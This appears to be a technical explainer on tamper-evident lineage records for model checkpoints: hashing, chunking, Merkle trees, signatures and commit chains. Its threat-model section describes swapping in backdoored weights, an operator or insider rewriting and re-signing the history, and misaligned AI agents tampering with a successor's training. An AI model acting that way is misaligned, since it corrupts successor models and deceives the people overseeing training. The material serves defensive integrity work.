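# Tamper-evident lineage records for trained model checkpoints

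## Checkpoints, hashes and what a lineage record must prove

A checkpoint is a set of files that saves the state of a machine-learning training run so that the run can resume after a stop. A lineage record, kept alongside those files, lists which earlier checkpoint each one came from and the data, code and settings that led from one to the other. The record is tamper-evident if nobody can alter it without leaving a mismatch that a careful reader can find. This is weaker than tamper-proof, because someone with the right access can still overwrite or delete files, but not unnoticed.

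Ordinary training logs are not tamper-evident, since anyone with write access can edit them. The literature review *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a shift from such logs towards records built on cryptographic hashes. Some of these designs borrow their structure from Git, the version-control program that most software developers use. They split each checkpoint into pieces that never change, link each checkpoint to its predecessor, and keep one small changeable label for the current checkpoint.

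### What a run saves

A neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, make up only about a third of a typical checkpoint. Most of the rest belongs to the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights after each batch of data. Most large language models are trained with optimizers from the Adam family, which keep running averages of each weight's gradient (the direction and size of the suggested change) and of the gradient's square. According to *LLMTailor* (2026), resuming training from a checkpoint without these averages can cause large spikes or noisy updates.

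*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) itemises what a checkpoint contains. The weights and the optimizer's two averages take 4 bytes each, or 12 bytes per parameter, which comes to 1,863 GiB for a model with 166.7 billion parameters. The rest, made up of step counters, the position in the training data, the state of the random-number generator and the configuration, takes less than 0.04 GiB. This small remainder matters for lineage because without it nobody can work out which data the next step would have used.

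Checkpoint size per parameter varies with the software. *LLMTailor* counts at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model, or 14 bytes per parameter, and a common rule of thumb is 16. One run may also save more than one kind of checkpoint, so "the checkpoint at step 6,000" can refer to two different sets of bytes. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a run that saves a full checkpoint of 923 GB to resume from and a separate copy of the weights, about 225 GB, for serving and evaluation.

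Training runs save checkpoints often so that they can resume after a machine fails or return to an earlier state if training goes wrong. Some developers also publish these intermediate checkpoints for research. *Olmo 3* (2025) released all of them for its family of open language models. For the 7-billion-parameter version, they come roughly every 4 billion tokens (word fragments) of training text, according to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026). *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) lists step 2,000 at about 8.4 billion tokens and the end of the first training stage at step 1,413,814. That works out to roughly one checkpoint per thousand steps, or about 1,400 from the first stage.

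### Why it matters which one

An evaluation score applies to one checkpoint. *How2Everything* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model scores 0.09 at step 9,000 and 10.43 at step 928,646 on a benchmark of how-to instructions. The same model scores 22.29 after a further stage called mid-training and 27.36 after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Someone who attaches the post-training score to the weights from step 928,646 reports more than twice the score those weights achieved.

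Later training and release also depend on which checkpoint is chosen. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a family of models in which each larger one is grown from a smaller one. The team ran exploratory tests on the 5-billion-parameter model at step 88,981, then grew the next model from step 101,000. Its public 120-billion-parameter model comes from step 5,161, although training continued to step 5,184. To confirm the identity of the three smaller releases, the team checked their file sizes against published parameter counts and found that they agreed to within 0.004 percent. This is decent evidence that each release has the right architecture, but it can't show which step the weights came from, because all checkpoints of a model are practically the same size.

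### The pieces, in one example

At 16 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 112 GB. Saving one every 1,000 steps produces 672 GB after six checkpoints.

```
step   1,000     2,000     3,000     4,000     5,000     6,000
        C1  <---  C2  <---  C3  <---  C4  <---  C5  <---  C6

^

|

"main"
```

C1 to C6 are commits, one for each checkpoint, and each arrow points from a commit to its parent. "main" is a pointer, currently to C6. The operator is the organisation that trains the model and runs its storage.

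Tamper-evident lineage records depend on cryptographic hash functions, which turn any amount of data into a short string of fixed length. The common function SHA-256 produces 32 bytes, whether the input is a sentence or a 112 GB file. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one bit gives an entirely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a hash. Anyone who has the correct hash can therefore check a copy of the file from any source, but making sure they have the correct hash is much harder.

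Storage software splits a checkpoint file into chunks and stores each chunk under its hash, which serves as its content address. An altered chunk no longer matches its address. A manifest lists the addresses of the chunks needed to reassemble the checkpoint. Chunk sizes and boundaries affect efficiency more than security.

A commit is a small record that contains the address of a manifest, the name of the parent commit, and a description of the training inputs. The commit's own name is the hash of those contents. Writing H for the hash function:

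name(C6) = H( manifest of C6, name(C5), data, code and settings for steps 5,001 to 6,000 )

The name of C5 depends in the same way on C4, and so on back to C1. The 32-byte name of C6 therefore fixes the entire chain, and anyone who rewrites C2 ends up with a different C6. A checkpoint's lineage is the chain of commits reached by following parent links, and it need not be a straight line. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that developers also merge several checkpoints into one, or train a small model to imitate a larger one, which gives the result several parents.

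Chunks, manifests and commits never change, so readers need an updatable pointer to find the current commit. The pointer consists of a name, such as "main", and the hash of that commit. It is stored in a pointer store, which may be a database, a file or a service. When the run reaches step 7,000, the training software writes a new commit, C7, and then replaces the hash behind "main". Somebody must therefore be able to change these few dozen bytes, which readers rely on to find hundreds of gigabytes of fixed history.

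Digital signatures connect data to a person or organisation. A signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature on a given commit, and anyone can check that signature with the public key. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly these bytes, but not that the signed statement is true.

A Merkle tree reduces a large set of items to a single hash. Software hashes every item, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, called the Merkle root. Changing any item changes the root. To prove that one item belongs to a set of 1,024, the prover supplies ten neighbouring hashes, 320 bytes in all, and the checker recomputes the path up to the root. FG-Trac, the system described in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026), builds a Merkle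 tree from the logs of a machine-learning pipeline. It publishes only the root, so an outsider can verify one log entry while the others stay private.

### Four questions for an auditor

Suppose an auditor follows "main" and downloads 112 GB. There are four things to find out, and it is easy to take an answer to one of them for an answer to another:

- Are these the original bytes?
- Who vouches for them?
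- What did they descend from?
- Is this the current and complete history?

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), published by the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project hosted by the standards body OASIS, divides claims about a model into three categories. An integrity claim ties model X to a particular hash. A provenance claim ties model X to the process P and inputs I that produced it. A generic property claim covers anything else worth attesting, such as a benchmark score. Each claim ends with "as attested by identity A", and a signature ties A to the claim.

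A hash lets an auditor check whether a checkpoint's bytes are the original ones, provided the auditor has a trusted hash to compare against. A signature shows who vouches for those bytes. CoSAI acknowledges that signing shifts trust more than it creates it, because consumers must decide whether to trust identity A before they check the signature. If A turns out to have lied, they trust A less in future. Claims about a model's properties are more useful when they refer to a hash instead of the model's name, because a good score for checkpoint C4 then can't be passed off as a score for C6.

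Showing that one checkpoint descends from another requires provenance claims, and in practice these are patchy. *Coopshift* (2026), which compared models at successive stages of training, relied partly on model cards, the descriptive pages that developers publish with a model. SmolLM2's fine-tuned release was listed with a parent that had a longer context window than the base model tested, which was the published 1.7-billion-parameter endpoint. Such a mismatch can occur without anyone doing anything wrong.

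Developers trained Stable Diffusion and other image generators on LAION-5B, a collection of some five billion captioned images. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than a thousand confirmed items of child sexual abuse material in the dataset, and recommended withdrawing models trained on it where feasible. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, nobody could automate the withdrawals because no software connected the dataset to the models that descended from it.

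None of CoSAI's three categories covers whether a history is current and complete. If the operator signs C4 with a full set of claims, then discovers a fault and corrects it in C5, every signature on C4 stays valid. A reader who receives C4 under the name "main" can verify the bytes, the signer and the ancestry back to C1 without learning that C5 and C6 exist. CoSAI writes that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model, which seems right, but a distributor can keep handing out C4 without altering it. Attacks on the pointer therefore deserve separate treatment.

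### Why so much rests on the record

When ordinary software has a reproducible build, the same source code in the same environment yields the same program bit for bit, so an outside party can rebuild it and compare hashes. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that training offers no such check. Two runs of the same procedure on the same machines produce different weights, so a mismatch after a second run proves nothing. A matching hash authenticates the file but does not show how it was produced. They conclude that the record made during training is the only authoritative account of a checkpoint's origin.

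This happens because computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the sum. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in single precision, where adding 10⁻⁶ to 10⁸ and then subtracting 10⁸ gives zero, but subtracting 10⁸ from itself and then adding 10⁻⁶ gives the correct answer, 10⁻⁶. Graphics processors add up thousands of partial results in whatever order those results finish, and the differences compound over millions of steps.

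Software can, however, make training exactly repeatable by forcing a fixed order of addition, and Qiang and colleagues report that bit-identical training is increasingly standard in industry. This slows training. For one widely used implementation of the attention mechanism, the deterministic version of the backward pass, which computes the gradients, can lose up to 37.9 percent of throughput. Their scheduling method makes that pass up to 1.28 times faster than the deterministic baseline. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training software of DeepSeek-V4, a frontier model, as deterministic from end to end. Operators seem able to make training exactly repeatable if they choose to, but many runs have not been set up that way.

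An auditor needs the lineage record even if the training run is fully repeatable. To repeat steps 5,001 to 6,000, the auditor needs the starting checkpoint, the batches in their original order, the random seeds, the code version and quite possibly the same hardware, and must get all of this from the record. Repeating the whole run would take about as much compute as the original training. Schemes that need less compute, such as *SciCheck* (2026), also depend on the record, because they re-run a random sample of segments from committed checkpoints and measure how far the results are from the committed weights.

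### Who might tamper with it

An outsider with access to storage, say through stolen credentials, could replace the real model's weights with those of a poisoned model trained separately. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, call this a model swap. The attacker may want to put a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by some trigger, in every product built on the checkpoint. Sabotage is simpler, since the attacker only has to make the next run start from a worse state. Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely attackers on the integrity of AI systems, and see signed checkpoints, with a provenance check at each stage of development, as the most promising defence against swaps.

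Insiders start with legitimate access and perhaps the right to sign. They may act for a foreign intelligence service, from conviction or out of a grievance, and an engineer might simply want to hide a mistake. CoSAI singles out the period between the end of training and publication, when an insider could change a model before anyone signs it. Banerjee and Aarne are particularly worried about senior executives, who can often override security controls. The two also list misaligned AI agents, which might interfere with a successor's training to pass on their own goals. An agent that works with an engineer's credentials has an insider's powers, so a lineage record has to treat it as an insider.

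Banerjee and Aarne worry less about crude edits to the weights, such as added noise, because developers log the loss, a measure of the model's error, at each checkpoint, and sudden damage would stand out in the log. This argument holds as long as the log is intact, but an insider who can edit the weights may well be able to edit the log too.

A storage provider controls what each reader receives. It probably has little to gain from substituting a poisoned model of its own, but it could hide a data loss by restoring last week's backup. A government could also compel it to serve one customer different data from what the others receive.

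The remaining threat is the operator. Cesarano and Monperrus list reasons why developers prefer to keep lineage opaque: licences that forbid disclosure of training data, trade secrets and fear of liability. The same motives could lead an operator to go beyond withholding information and erase a forbidden dataset from the history, or claim that it released the checkpoint that passed a safety test when it released a different one. Hashes and signatures alone offer little protection against this, because the operator holds the keys. It can rewrite C2, recompute every commit after it, sign the new chain with its genuine key and move "main" to the new C6. The forged history would pass every check described so far unless the verifier had recorded the old name of C6.

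## Storing a checkpoint as content-addressed chunks

A commit records a checkpoint by naming its manifest, so the manifest has to pin down every byte. The software that saves the checkpoint gets there in six steps:

1. Write out the tensors (the arrays of numbers that make up the weights and the optimizer's averages) in a fixed order, along with the small remaining state.
2. Cut the resulting stream of bytes into chunks.
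3. Hash each chunk.
4. Store each chunk under its hash, unless the store already holds it.
5. Write the chunk hashes, in order, into the manifest.
6. Compute a Merkle root over that list.

The fixed order matters because a hash depends on the sequence of the bytes as well as their values. Two programs that save the same state produce the same stream if both sort tensors by name and use the same number format. The chunks also have to reach storage before the manifest, so that a crash partway through may leave unused chunks but never a manifest that refers to missing chunks.

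The open-source library tensorcas is a small working example. Its developer, olamyy, explains in *TensorCAS* that it splits each tensor into 1 MB chunks, hashes them with BLAKE3 and checks which hashes are new. It compresses the new chunks and writes each one to a temporary file before renaming it, so no reader sees a half-written chunk. Because it hashes chunks before compressing them, switching to another compression format later leaves every address unchanged.

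### The example in numbers

A 4 MiB chunk holds 4,194,304 bytes, so a 112 GB checkpoint yields about 26,700 chunks. At 32 bytes per hash, the list of hashes in the manifest takes up about 0.85 MB, less than a hundred-thousandth of the checkpoint. Reducing 26,700 hashes to the Merkle root takes 15 rounds of pairing, so a proof for a single chunk consists of 15 hashes, or 480 bytes. Someone who has only the root can download one chunk with its proof and check it without the rest of the checkpoint.

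Smaller chunks allow finer checks, but the list grows quickly:

| Chunk size | Chunks per checkpoint | Hash list | Proof for one chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 KiB | 13.7 million | 437.5 MB | 24 hashes, 768 bytes |
| 64 KiB | 1.7 million | 55 MB | 21 hashes, 672 bytes |
| 256 KiB | 427,000 | 14 MB | 19 hashes, 608 bytes |
| 4 MiB | 26,700 | 0.85 MB | 15 hashes, 480 bytes |
| 512 MiB | 209 | 7 KB | 8 hashes, 256 bytes |

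A long list can itself be stored as chunks. Epic Games' *The Lore Version Control System* describes a design for very large repositories that does this. Lore limits chunks to 256 KiB. When a list exceeds that limit, Lore splits it into chunks and writes a shorter list of those chunks, repeating this until the list fits in one chunk.

The writer and the auditor must build the Merkle tree by the same rules. Several levels of this tree have an odd number of hashes. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes a system that adds a padding node in such cases, while other software carries the leftover hash up a level, which gives a different root. Careful designs also put one prefix before chunks and another before pairs of hashes. Otherwise an attacker could present a pair of inner hashes as a chunk.

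### Where to cut

The simplest policy is to treat each file as a single chunk. Git LFS, Git's extension for large files, does this by hashing each file whole. *TensorDex* (2026) points out that if one byte changes, this method can't detect what the new version shares with the old. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, measured how much storage the policy would save on Hugging Face, the largest public model repository. Of 5.7 million model files, 1.2 million were exact duplicates, but removing them would free only 8.2 percent of 11.89 petabytes.

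Fixed-size chunking splits a file at regular intervals, such as every 4 MiB. Software can choose the boundaries without reading the data, and the same bytes always give the same chunks and manifest. However, one extra byte near the start of a file shifts everything after it, so no later chunk matches the corresponding chunk in the previous checkpoint. This rarely happens inside the weights, because tensors keep their shapes during training. It can easily happen in a text header before the weights, for example when the step number gains a digit between step 9,000 and step 10,000.

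Content-defined chunking copes with insertions. The software slides a small window along the bytes and computes a short checksum Φ at each position. ForkBase, a storage system for versioned data that Lin, Yang and colleagues (2020) present in *ForkBase*, makes a cut wherever

Φ(b₁, b₂, …, b_k) mod 2^q = 0

which means that the last q bits of the checksum are zero. This happens about once every 2^q bytes, so q = 22 would give chunks of roughly 4 MiB. Shortly after an insertion the window reaches the same bytes as before, and the old cuts reappear. Lore uses a version of this method called FastCDC, with chunks that average 64 KiB.

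Content-defined chunking takes time because it scans every byte. Wang and colleagues put its speed at 50 to 100 MB per second, at which the example checkpoint would take 19 to 37 minutes. A bigger problem for auditing is that an auditor who chunks an authentic file from scratch could get a mismatch. After an edit, fresh cuts can land in different places even in stretches that didn't change, so Lore reuses the old cuts there. Epic Games acknowledges that the same bytes can then have several legitimate addresses, depending on the file's history. Lore therefore also offers fixed-size chunks for applications that need one address per content. ForkBase instead uses a tree whose shape depends only on its records, not on the order of edits, so equal data always has an equal root.

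Per-tensor chunking stores each tensor as one chunk. Files in the common safetensors format begin with a header that lists each tensor's name, shape, number type and position, so software can find the tensors without scanning the file. Wang and colleagues found that most of the duplicates content-defined chunking had detected in model files were repeated tensors. They report that hashing tensors directly finds about as many duplicates and needs much less bookkeeping. But a single tensor can take up gigabytes, and changing one number in it gives the whole tensor a new address.

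For training checkpoints, the best approach seems to be that of tensorcas, which splits each tensor separately into fixed-size chunks. A longer header then can't change where the weights are cut, and anyone can reproduce the cuts.

All these methods tie a checkpoint's address to the chunk size. Snix's *Blobstore*, the documentation of an open-source software packaging project, describes using the BLAKE3 hash of the raw bytes as the address instead. BLAKE3 is internally a Merkle tree over 1 KiB blocks, so a server can split the file in any way and still prove that any part belongs to it. An operator could therefore move from 4 MiB chunks to 64 KiB ones without changing any checkpoint's address. A reader sometimes has to fetch slightly more data than it needs, since only complete blocks can be checked.

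### How much deduplication saves

Deduplication, which stores identical chunks only once, can greatly reduce the storage needed for ordinary data. Lin and colleagues loaded a table of text into ForkBase, where it took up 338.54 KB. Loading a second table that differed by one word added 0.04 KB.

Successive training checkpoints, however, share practically no chunks. A 4 MiB chunk holds about a million 4-byte numbers, and a change in any one of them produces a new address. Ordinary training adjusts practically all of them at every step. olamyy trained ResNet-18, a small image classifier, and found that essentially no 1 MB chunks survived from one pass over the data to the next. C1 to C6 would therefore take up the full 672 GB.

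Storing compressed differences between checkpoints helps only a little. In the same tests, the compressed differences were 58 to 92 percent of the original size late in training, when the weights changed slowly, but 117 to 131 percent early on. The increase is odd because the compressor, Zstandard, adds well under one percent to data it can't shrink. Perhaps the differences used a wider number format than the weights.

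Deduplication saves space when training leaves most tensors unchanged. olamyy ran eight experiments of ten checkpoints each from one pretrained ResNet-18, in which only the final layer differed between runs. The checkpoints took 3.3 GB as ordinary files and 39.7 MB in the tensorcas library, slightly more than one copy of the shared layers. These are one developer's benchmarks on a small model, and the library's documentation, Olamyy's *tensorcas*, reports a smaller saving of 49 percent for another network with frozen layers.

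Frozen layers can also change during training. ResNet-18 keeps running averages of the data that passes through it, and the training library PyTorch updates these even when the weights around them stay fixed. According to Olamyy, this limits the share of unchanged tensors to about 48 percent. The documentation recommends switching the model to evaluation mode just before saving, but that can't undo updates from earlier training steps. The frozen layers need to stay in evaluation mode throughout training.

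Many fine-tuned models differ slightly from their base model in a large number of weights, so exact matching misses the similarity. Wang and colleagues compare each weight in the fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the base, bit by bit, and record only which bits differ. Most differences fall in the least significant bits, which leaves long runs of zeros that compress well. Combined with file and tensor deduplication, the method losslessly reduced the size of a sample of 1,742 models by 49.5 percent. It works with a content-addressed store as long as the store computes each address from the restored bytes. However, deleting the base makes the fine-tuned model unreadable.

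Sharing chunks between customers creates a different risk, because lineage audits circulate manifests containing chunk hashes, and a poorly designed store might give anyone with a hash access to another customer's weights. Lore stores identical chunks once on disk but serves them only within each customer's own partition. To reuse a chunk from another partition on upload, a customer must prove that they have the bytes.

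For a pretraining run, the better reasons to use chunks are that an auditor can check them one at a time and that an interrupted upload can resume with the chunks still missing. Saving disk space is a poor reason to use them.

### Choosing a hash function and replacing it

ForkBase uses SHA-256, while Lore and tensorcas use BLAKE3. Both functions produce 32-byte hashes, and finding two inputs with the same hash would take on the order of 2¹²⁸ attempts. SHA-256 is a US government standard that signing tools widely support, and recent Intel and AMD processors have instructions for it. Epic Games chose BLAKE3 because it is faster in plain software on long inputs and can hash one file on many processor cores at once. Hashing on many cores is less of an advantage once a file is split into chunks, because different cores can then hash different chunks with any function. SHA-256 is the conservative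 choice for a record that outsiders may need to check for many years.

SHA-1, an older function with 20-byte hashes, is unsafe. In 2017 researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. Since 2020 attackers have been able to create such pairs even when they choose how each file begins, for tens of thousands of dollars in computing time. An insider could prepare two versions of a chunk, submit the harmless one for testing, and later swap in the other under the same address. The known attacks don't let anyone match a chunk that somebody else has already written, but a lineage record is also meant to reveal tampering by insiders. Git began with SHA-1 and now supports SHA-256 as well. MD5 is even weaker, and Epic Games notes that Perforce, a version-control system for large files, still relies on it.

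Replacing a hash function is awkward because each chunk's hash is also its address. A new function gives every chunk a new address, which changes every manifest and every commit that refers to a manifest. The operator can't edit the old commits without breaking the chain, so it makes more sense to leave them in place and add a table that maps old addresses to new ones. Software re-reads each chunk, checks it against its old hash, computes the new hash and writes both into the table. The operator then commits the table under the new function and uses only the new addresses from then on.

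The chunks have to be rehashed with a new function before attackers can break the old one. After that, a match with the old hash no longer shows which of two colliding chunks was the original. For a run with 1,400 checkpoints of 112 GB, rehashing requires reading 157 TB, which takes about 22 hours at 2 GB per second. The writer can make this easier by labeling every hash with the name of its function, since SHA-256 and BLAKE3 hashes look alike. It can also record both hashes from the start, which adds 0.85 MB per checkpoint.

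### Hashing at training speed

Gan and Ghodsi report that GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, takes 34 seconds to save and up to 26 seconds to hash on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash function. At 4 bytes per parameter, the model is about 6.4 GB, so hashing the example checkpoint at the slowest rate would take about seven and a half minutes. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, estimate several minutes for 100 GB with SHA-256. But they also estimate 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 GB, which works out to only 36 to 72 seconds per 100 GB.

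Whether hashing is too slow depends on how often the run saves. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training a 7-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens (roughly 1,000 steps of an Olmo 3 run) takes about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations. That is 14 minutes on 500 graphics processors (GPUs) if each sustains 400 trillion operations per second. If the run saves every 1,000 steps and hashes in the background, even the slowest estimate fits between saves, and 16 cores hashing separate chunks would cut it to about half a minute. Hashing becomes a burden for operators who check a model every time they load it.

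Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, moves hashing to the GPU. Each thread hashes one block of 8,192 bytes, and further threads combine the results into a Merkle root. Their fastest version was 11 to 269 times faster than the CPU. SHA-256 gained least because the CPU already has special instructions for it. The comparison somewhat overstates the GPU's advantage, since the baseline hashed each model in one sequential pass and left most of a 64-core CPU idle. The largest model they tested was GPT2-XL.

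Sentry also offers lattice hashing, which adds up the hashes of the blocks instead of pairing them. When one block changes, the software subtracts the old hash and adds the new one. But a sum doesn't allow short proofs about single blocks, so it is less useful to an auditor.

Besides being fast, hashing the tensors on the GPU before they leave its memory exposes changes made on the way to the disk. Spoczynski and Melara also worry that an attacker could alter a model after the processor has checked it but before the GPU uses it, and hashing on the GPU during loading closes that gap. For models that don't fit into GPU memory, they propose hashing one piece at a time and freeing the memory after each.

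The drawback of hashing tensors in memory is that the result differs from a hash of the file. Sentry can also produce different roots for the same weights, because its versions cut them into blocks differently. One version first copies all layers into a continuous stretch of memory, which doubles the memory needed, while the others cut each layer separately. The manifest therefore has to record which method the writer used.

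### Checkpoints from many machines

Large runs spread the model and optimizer over many GPUs, and each machine saves its own part, or shard. Gossman, Maurya and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* that DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, writes hundreds to thousands of files per checkpoint. TorchSnapshot, another saving tool, splits large objects into 512 MB pieces and saves each as a separate file. Writing so many files overloads the servers that track file names and locations. When the team grouped small writes into larger ones, throughput reached up to 7.6 times TorchSnapshot's.

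A content-addressed store can make this much worse if it writes one file per chunk, as tensorcas does. The example run would then create 26,700 files at every save, or 37 million over 1,400 checkpoints. Lore avoids the problem by appending many chunks to large packfiles and keeping an index of where each chunk starts. It handles chunks individually only when sending them over the network, which lets a failed transfer resume where it stopped.

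Hashing itself is easy to split across machines. With 64 machines, each one hashes 1.75 GB, or about 420 chunks, in roughly seven seconds at the slowest rate above. Spoczynski and Melara have every GPU hash its own shard and then combine the results into one root. But if the hashes are ordered by machine, the root depends on how many machines took part. An operator who loads C4 onto 128 machines and saves it again would then get a different root for identical weights.

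Ordering chunks by tensor name and by position within the complete tensor is safer. This is simple when a shard holds whole rows of a matrix. When it holds columns, its bytes are scattered through the complete tensor, and the machines have to exchange data before they can hash the agreed chunks. The alternative is to hash the shards as they are and describe their layout in the manifest, but then the address changes with the layout.

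One machine should act as coordinator and write the manifest only after all the others have reported. It also has to check that every shard comes from the same step. After a crash, a folder might contain 63 shards from step 6,000 and one from step 5,000. All 64 would match their own hashes, but the combined checkpoint would not match the model at any step of training.

### What a matching address proves

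A checkpoint that matches the address in C6 has the same bytes the writer hashed, but it may still contain a backdoor, come from different training than the commit describes, or be out of date. ForkBase's and Lore's designers both acknowledge that an address can't show whether a version is current. Lin and colleagues claim that ForkBase protects against malicious storage only for users who keep track of the latest version identifiers themselves. Lore's clients verify every chunk they receive, but the server keeps the pointers to the latest versions in a separate store, and clients trust it to report them correctly.

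Even the narrow guarantee holds only if the reader hashes the bytes again. olamyy describes a loading procedure for tensorcas that checks that every chunk exists and then reassembles them, but does not mention rehashing. An altered chunk would pass this check because it still exists under its old name. According to olamyy's documentation, the library also names manifests by run and step instead of by hash, so somebody with write access could replace the manifest for step 6,000 with a list of genuine chunks from step 5,000. A lineage record needs the manifest's own hash in the commit to make this substitution detectable.

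False alarms will probably be far more common than attacks. The same weights get a new address if the software saves the tensors in another order, adds a timestamp to the header or converts the numbers to a wider format. olamyy ran into this problem with XGBoost, a library for models made of decision trees. XGBoost saves the whole model as one text document that includes a count of training rounds, so every save produced a new hash even though the existing trees hadn't changed. Moving the count and other general information into a separate piece solved the problem.

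A sensible test is to save a checkpoint, load it, save it again and compare the two addresses. It also helps to keep a hash of each tensor's name, shape, number type and values. If the file's address differs but all the tensor hashes match, the auditor can attribute the difference to how the file was packaged.

Shortcuts in the checkpoint writer can cause the opposite error, an unchanged address for changed weights. For example, tensorcas can cache the last hash of each named array and reuse it on the next save instead of recalculating it. For a model with 5,000 decision trees, this cut the time per save from about 1,425 to 70 milliseconds. The shortcut is safe there because a finished tree never changes. A tensor in a neural network keeps its name while its contents change, so the same shortcut could record the old weights as the new checkpoint.

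When an operator removes a checkpoint, other manifests may still refer to some of its chunks, so tensorcas scans all remaining manifests and deletes only chunks that none of them lists. It also keeps any chunk less than 24 hours old, because a save in progress may have written chunks but not yet its manifest. Sometimes the operator has to remove data that the history still mentions, for example for legal reasons. Lore can erase a chunk's contents but keep its address, so that a reader gets a notice of removal instead of an apparent error. The hashes above that chunk still match, but nobody can rebuild the checkpoint.

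## Recording ancestry in commits and publishing them with a pointer

Once the chunks and the manifest are in storage, the writer records where they came from in a commit and publishes the commit by moving the pointer.

### What a commit should contain

For the example run, the commit for step 6,000 could contain these fields:

```
commit C6
  format         version 1, SHA-256
  manifest       Merkle root of the chunk list, chunk size
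  parents        C5 (continued training)
  steps          5,001 to 6,000
  data           Merkle root of the batches in order, reader position
  code           version of the training program
  configuration  hash of all settings and of the tokenizer
  environment    hash of the software image, type and number of GPUs
  random state   hash of every generator's state at step 6,000
  author         the training job and the person who started it
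  time           when the writer finished the save
```

The commit repeats the random state and data position stored in the checkpoint, so an auditor can compare them without downloading 112 GB. *Why Atomicity Matters to AI/ML Infrastructure* (Borrill, 2026) also counts gradient buffers as part of the training state. These hold partly summed gradients, so they matter only if the run saves partway through a batch.

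A commit's data field can give just a dataset's name and a shuffling seed if the loading software always turns them into the same batches. *BatchWeave* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes runs where this fails. Some pipelines decide which documents go into a batch during training, and in reinforcement learning the model generates its own examples. Whoever writes the commit then has to hash the batches the run actually used. The BatchWeave system stores every batch until training has moved safely past it, and gives each data reader a cursor consisting of a list version and a step number. The training software saves this cursor with the weights, and a commit could record it too.

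*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a draft internet standard that expired on 2 October 2026, proposes a signed Merkle root over all documents in the training corpus. The root fixes the set of documents, but it doesn't show the order in which the training run read them or whether it read them all.

The code field needs more than a Git commit, because engineers often run programs with uncommitted local changes. A hash of the whole software image covers these changes if the image contains the program. The configuration should be the final settings, after the software has filled in defaults and applied command-line options. It should also cover the tokenizer, which converts text into numbered tokens. Cesarano and Monperrus note that a checkpoint and its tokenizer have to stay together because their vocabularies must match.

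An operator who wants to keep settings secret can put a hash of them in the commit and show the settings to an auditor later. But anyone can guess a short value, such as a learning rate, by hashing likely candidates. The operator should therefore add a random number to the settings before hashing and store it with them.

The parent field needs the most care. If the software copies the parent's name from a configuration file and an engineer loads the wrong checkpoint, the commit will name the wrong parent and still pass every hash check. It is safer for the software to hash the loaded state and compare the result with the parent's manifest before the first training step. The author and time fields are unverified claims, since whoever writes the commit supplies both.

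All software that computes the commit's name must also encode the fields the same way. If a program just joins the values, "12" followed by "3" gives the same bytes as "1" followed by "23", and two different commits could share a name. Epic Games' Lore avoids this with a fixed layout of 320 bytes. Each commit stores hashes of the file tree and descriptive metadata, not the data itself. At that size, the 1,400 commits of a long run would take 448 KB, so an auditor could check the entire chain before downloading any weights.

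### How the chain reacts to an edit

With m for a commit's manifest root, d for its metadata and c for its name, the rule for naming commits becomes the chain rule

c_t = H(m_t, d_t, c_(t−1))

with a fixed value in place of the parent for C1. Suppose an insider wants to remove a forbidden dataset from the record of C3. The weights stay the same, so only d₃ changes:

```
        before the edit            after the edit
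C2      c2 = H(m2, d2, c1)         c2
C3      c3 = H(m3, d3, c2)         c3' = H(m3, d3', c2)
C4      c4 = H(m4, d4, c3)         c4' = H(m4, d4,  c3')
C5      c5 = H(m5, d5, c4)         c5' = H(m5, d5,  c4')
C6      c6 = H(m6, d6, c5)         c6' = H(m6, d6,  c5')
```

If the insider leaves C4 alone, its parent field still contains c₃, which no longer matches the edited record. Updating C4 moves the mismatch to C5, and so on up to the pointer. The insider can recompute all four names in far less than a second, and then only somebody who knows the old c₆ can notice the edit.

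An auditor with the old and new chains can also find where they diverge. The names match up to C2 and differ from C3 on. In a run with 1,400 commits, a binary search finds the first altered commit in about 11 comparisons.

A commit every 1,000 steps leaves a lot of training between records. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes a link for every step:

h_(t+1) = H(h_t, H(Δ_t), η_t, meta_t)

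Here Δ_t is the change to the model, η_t is the learning rate, and meta_t identifies the batch, step, epoch and schedule. The paper also defines h_t as a hash of the weights alone. Two runs that reach identical weights by different routes have the same weight hash but different chain hashes. A lineage record needs both. In a commit, the manifest root serves as the weight hash and the commit name as the chain hash.

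In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) also record every update. Each record contains fingerprints of the batch and of the weights and optimizer state before and after the update. The state after one update must match the state before the next, so inserting an undeclared update between updates 5,500 and 5,501 breaks the match. For a model with 2.02 billion parameters, recording increased training time by up to 19% and memory use by up to 11%.

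An operator could combine these records with ordinary commits. If each step's record held five 32-byte hashes, 1,000 steps would produce 160 KB of records, but the commit would need to include only their Merkle root.

### Branches, fine-tunes and merged models

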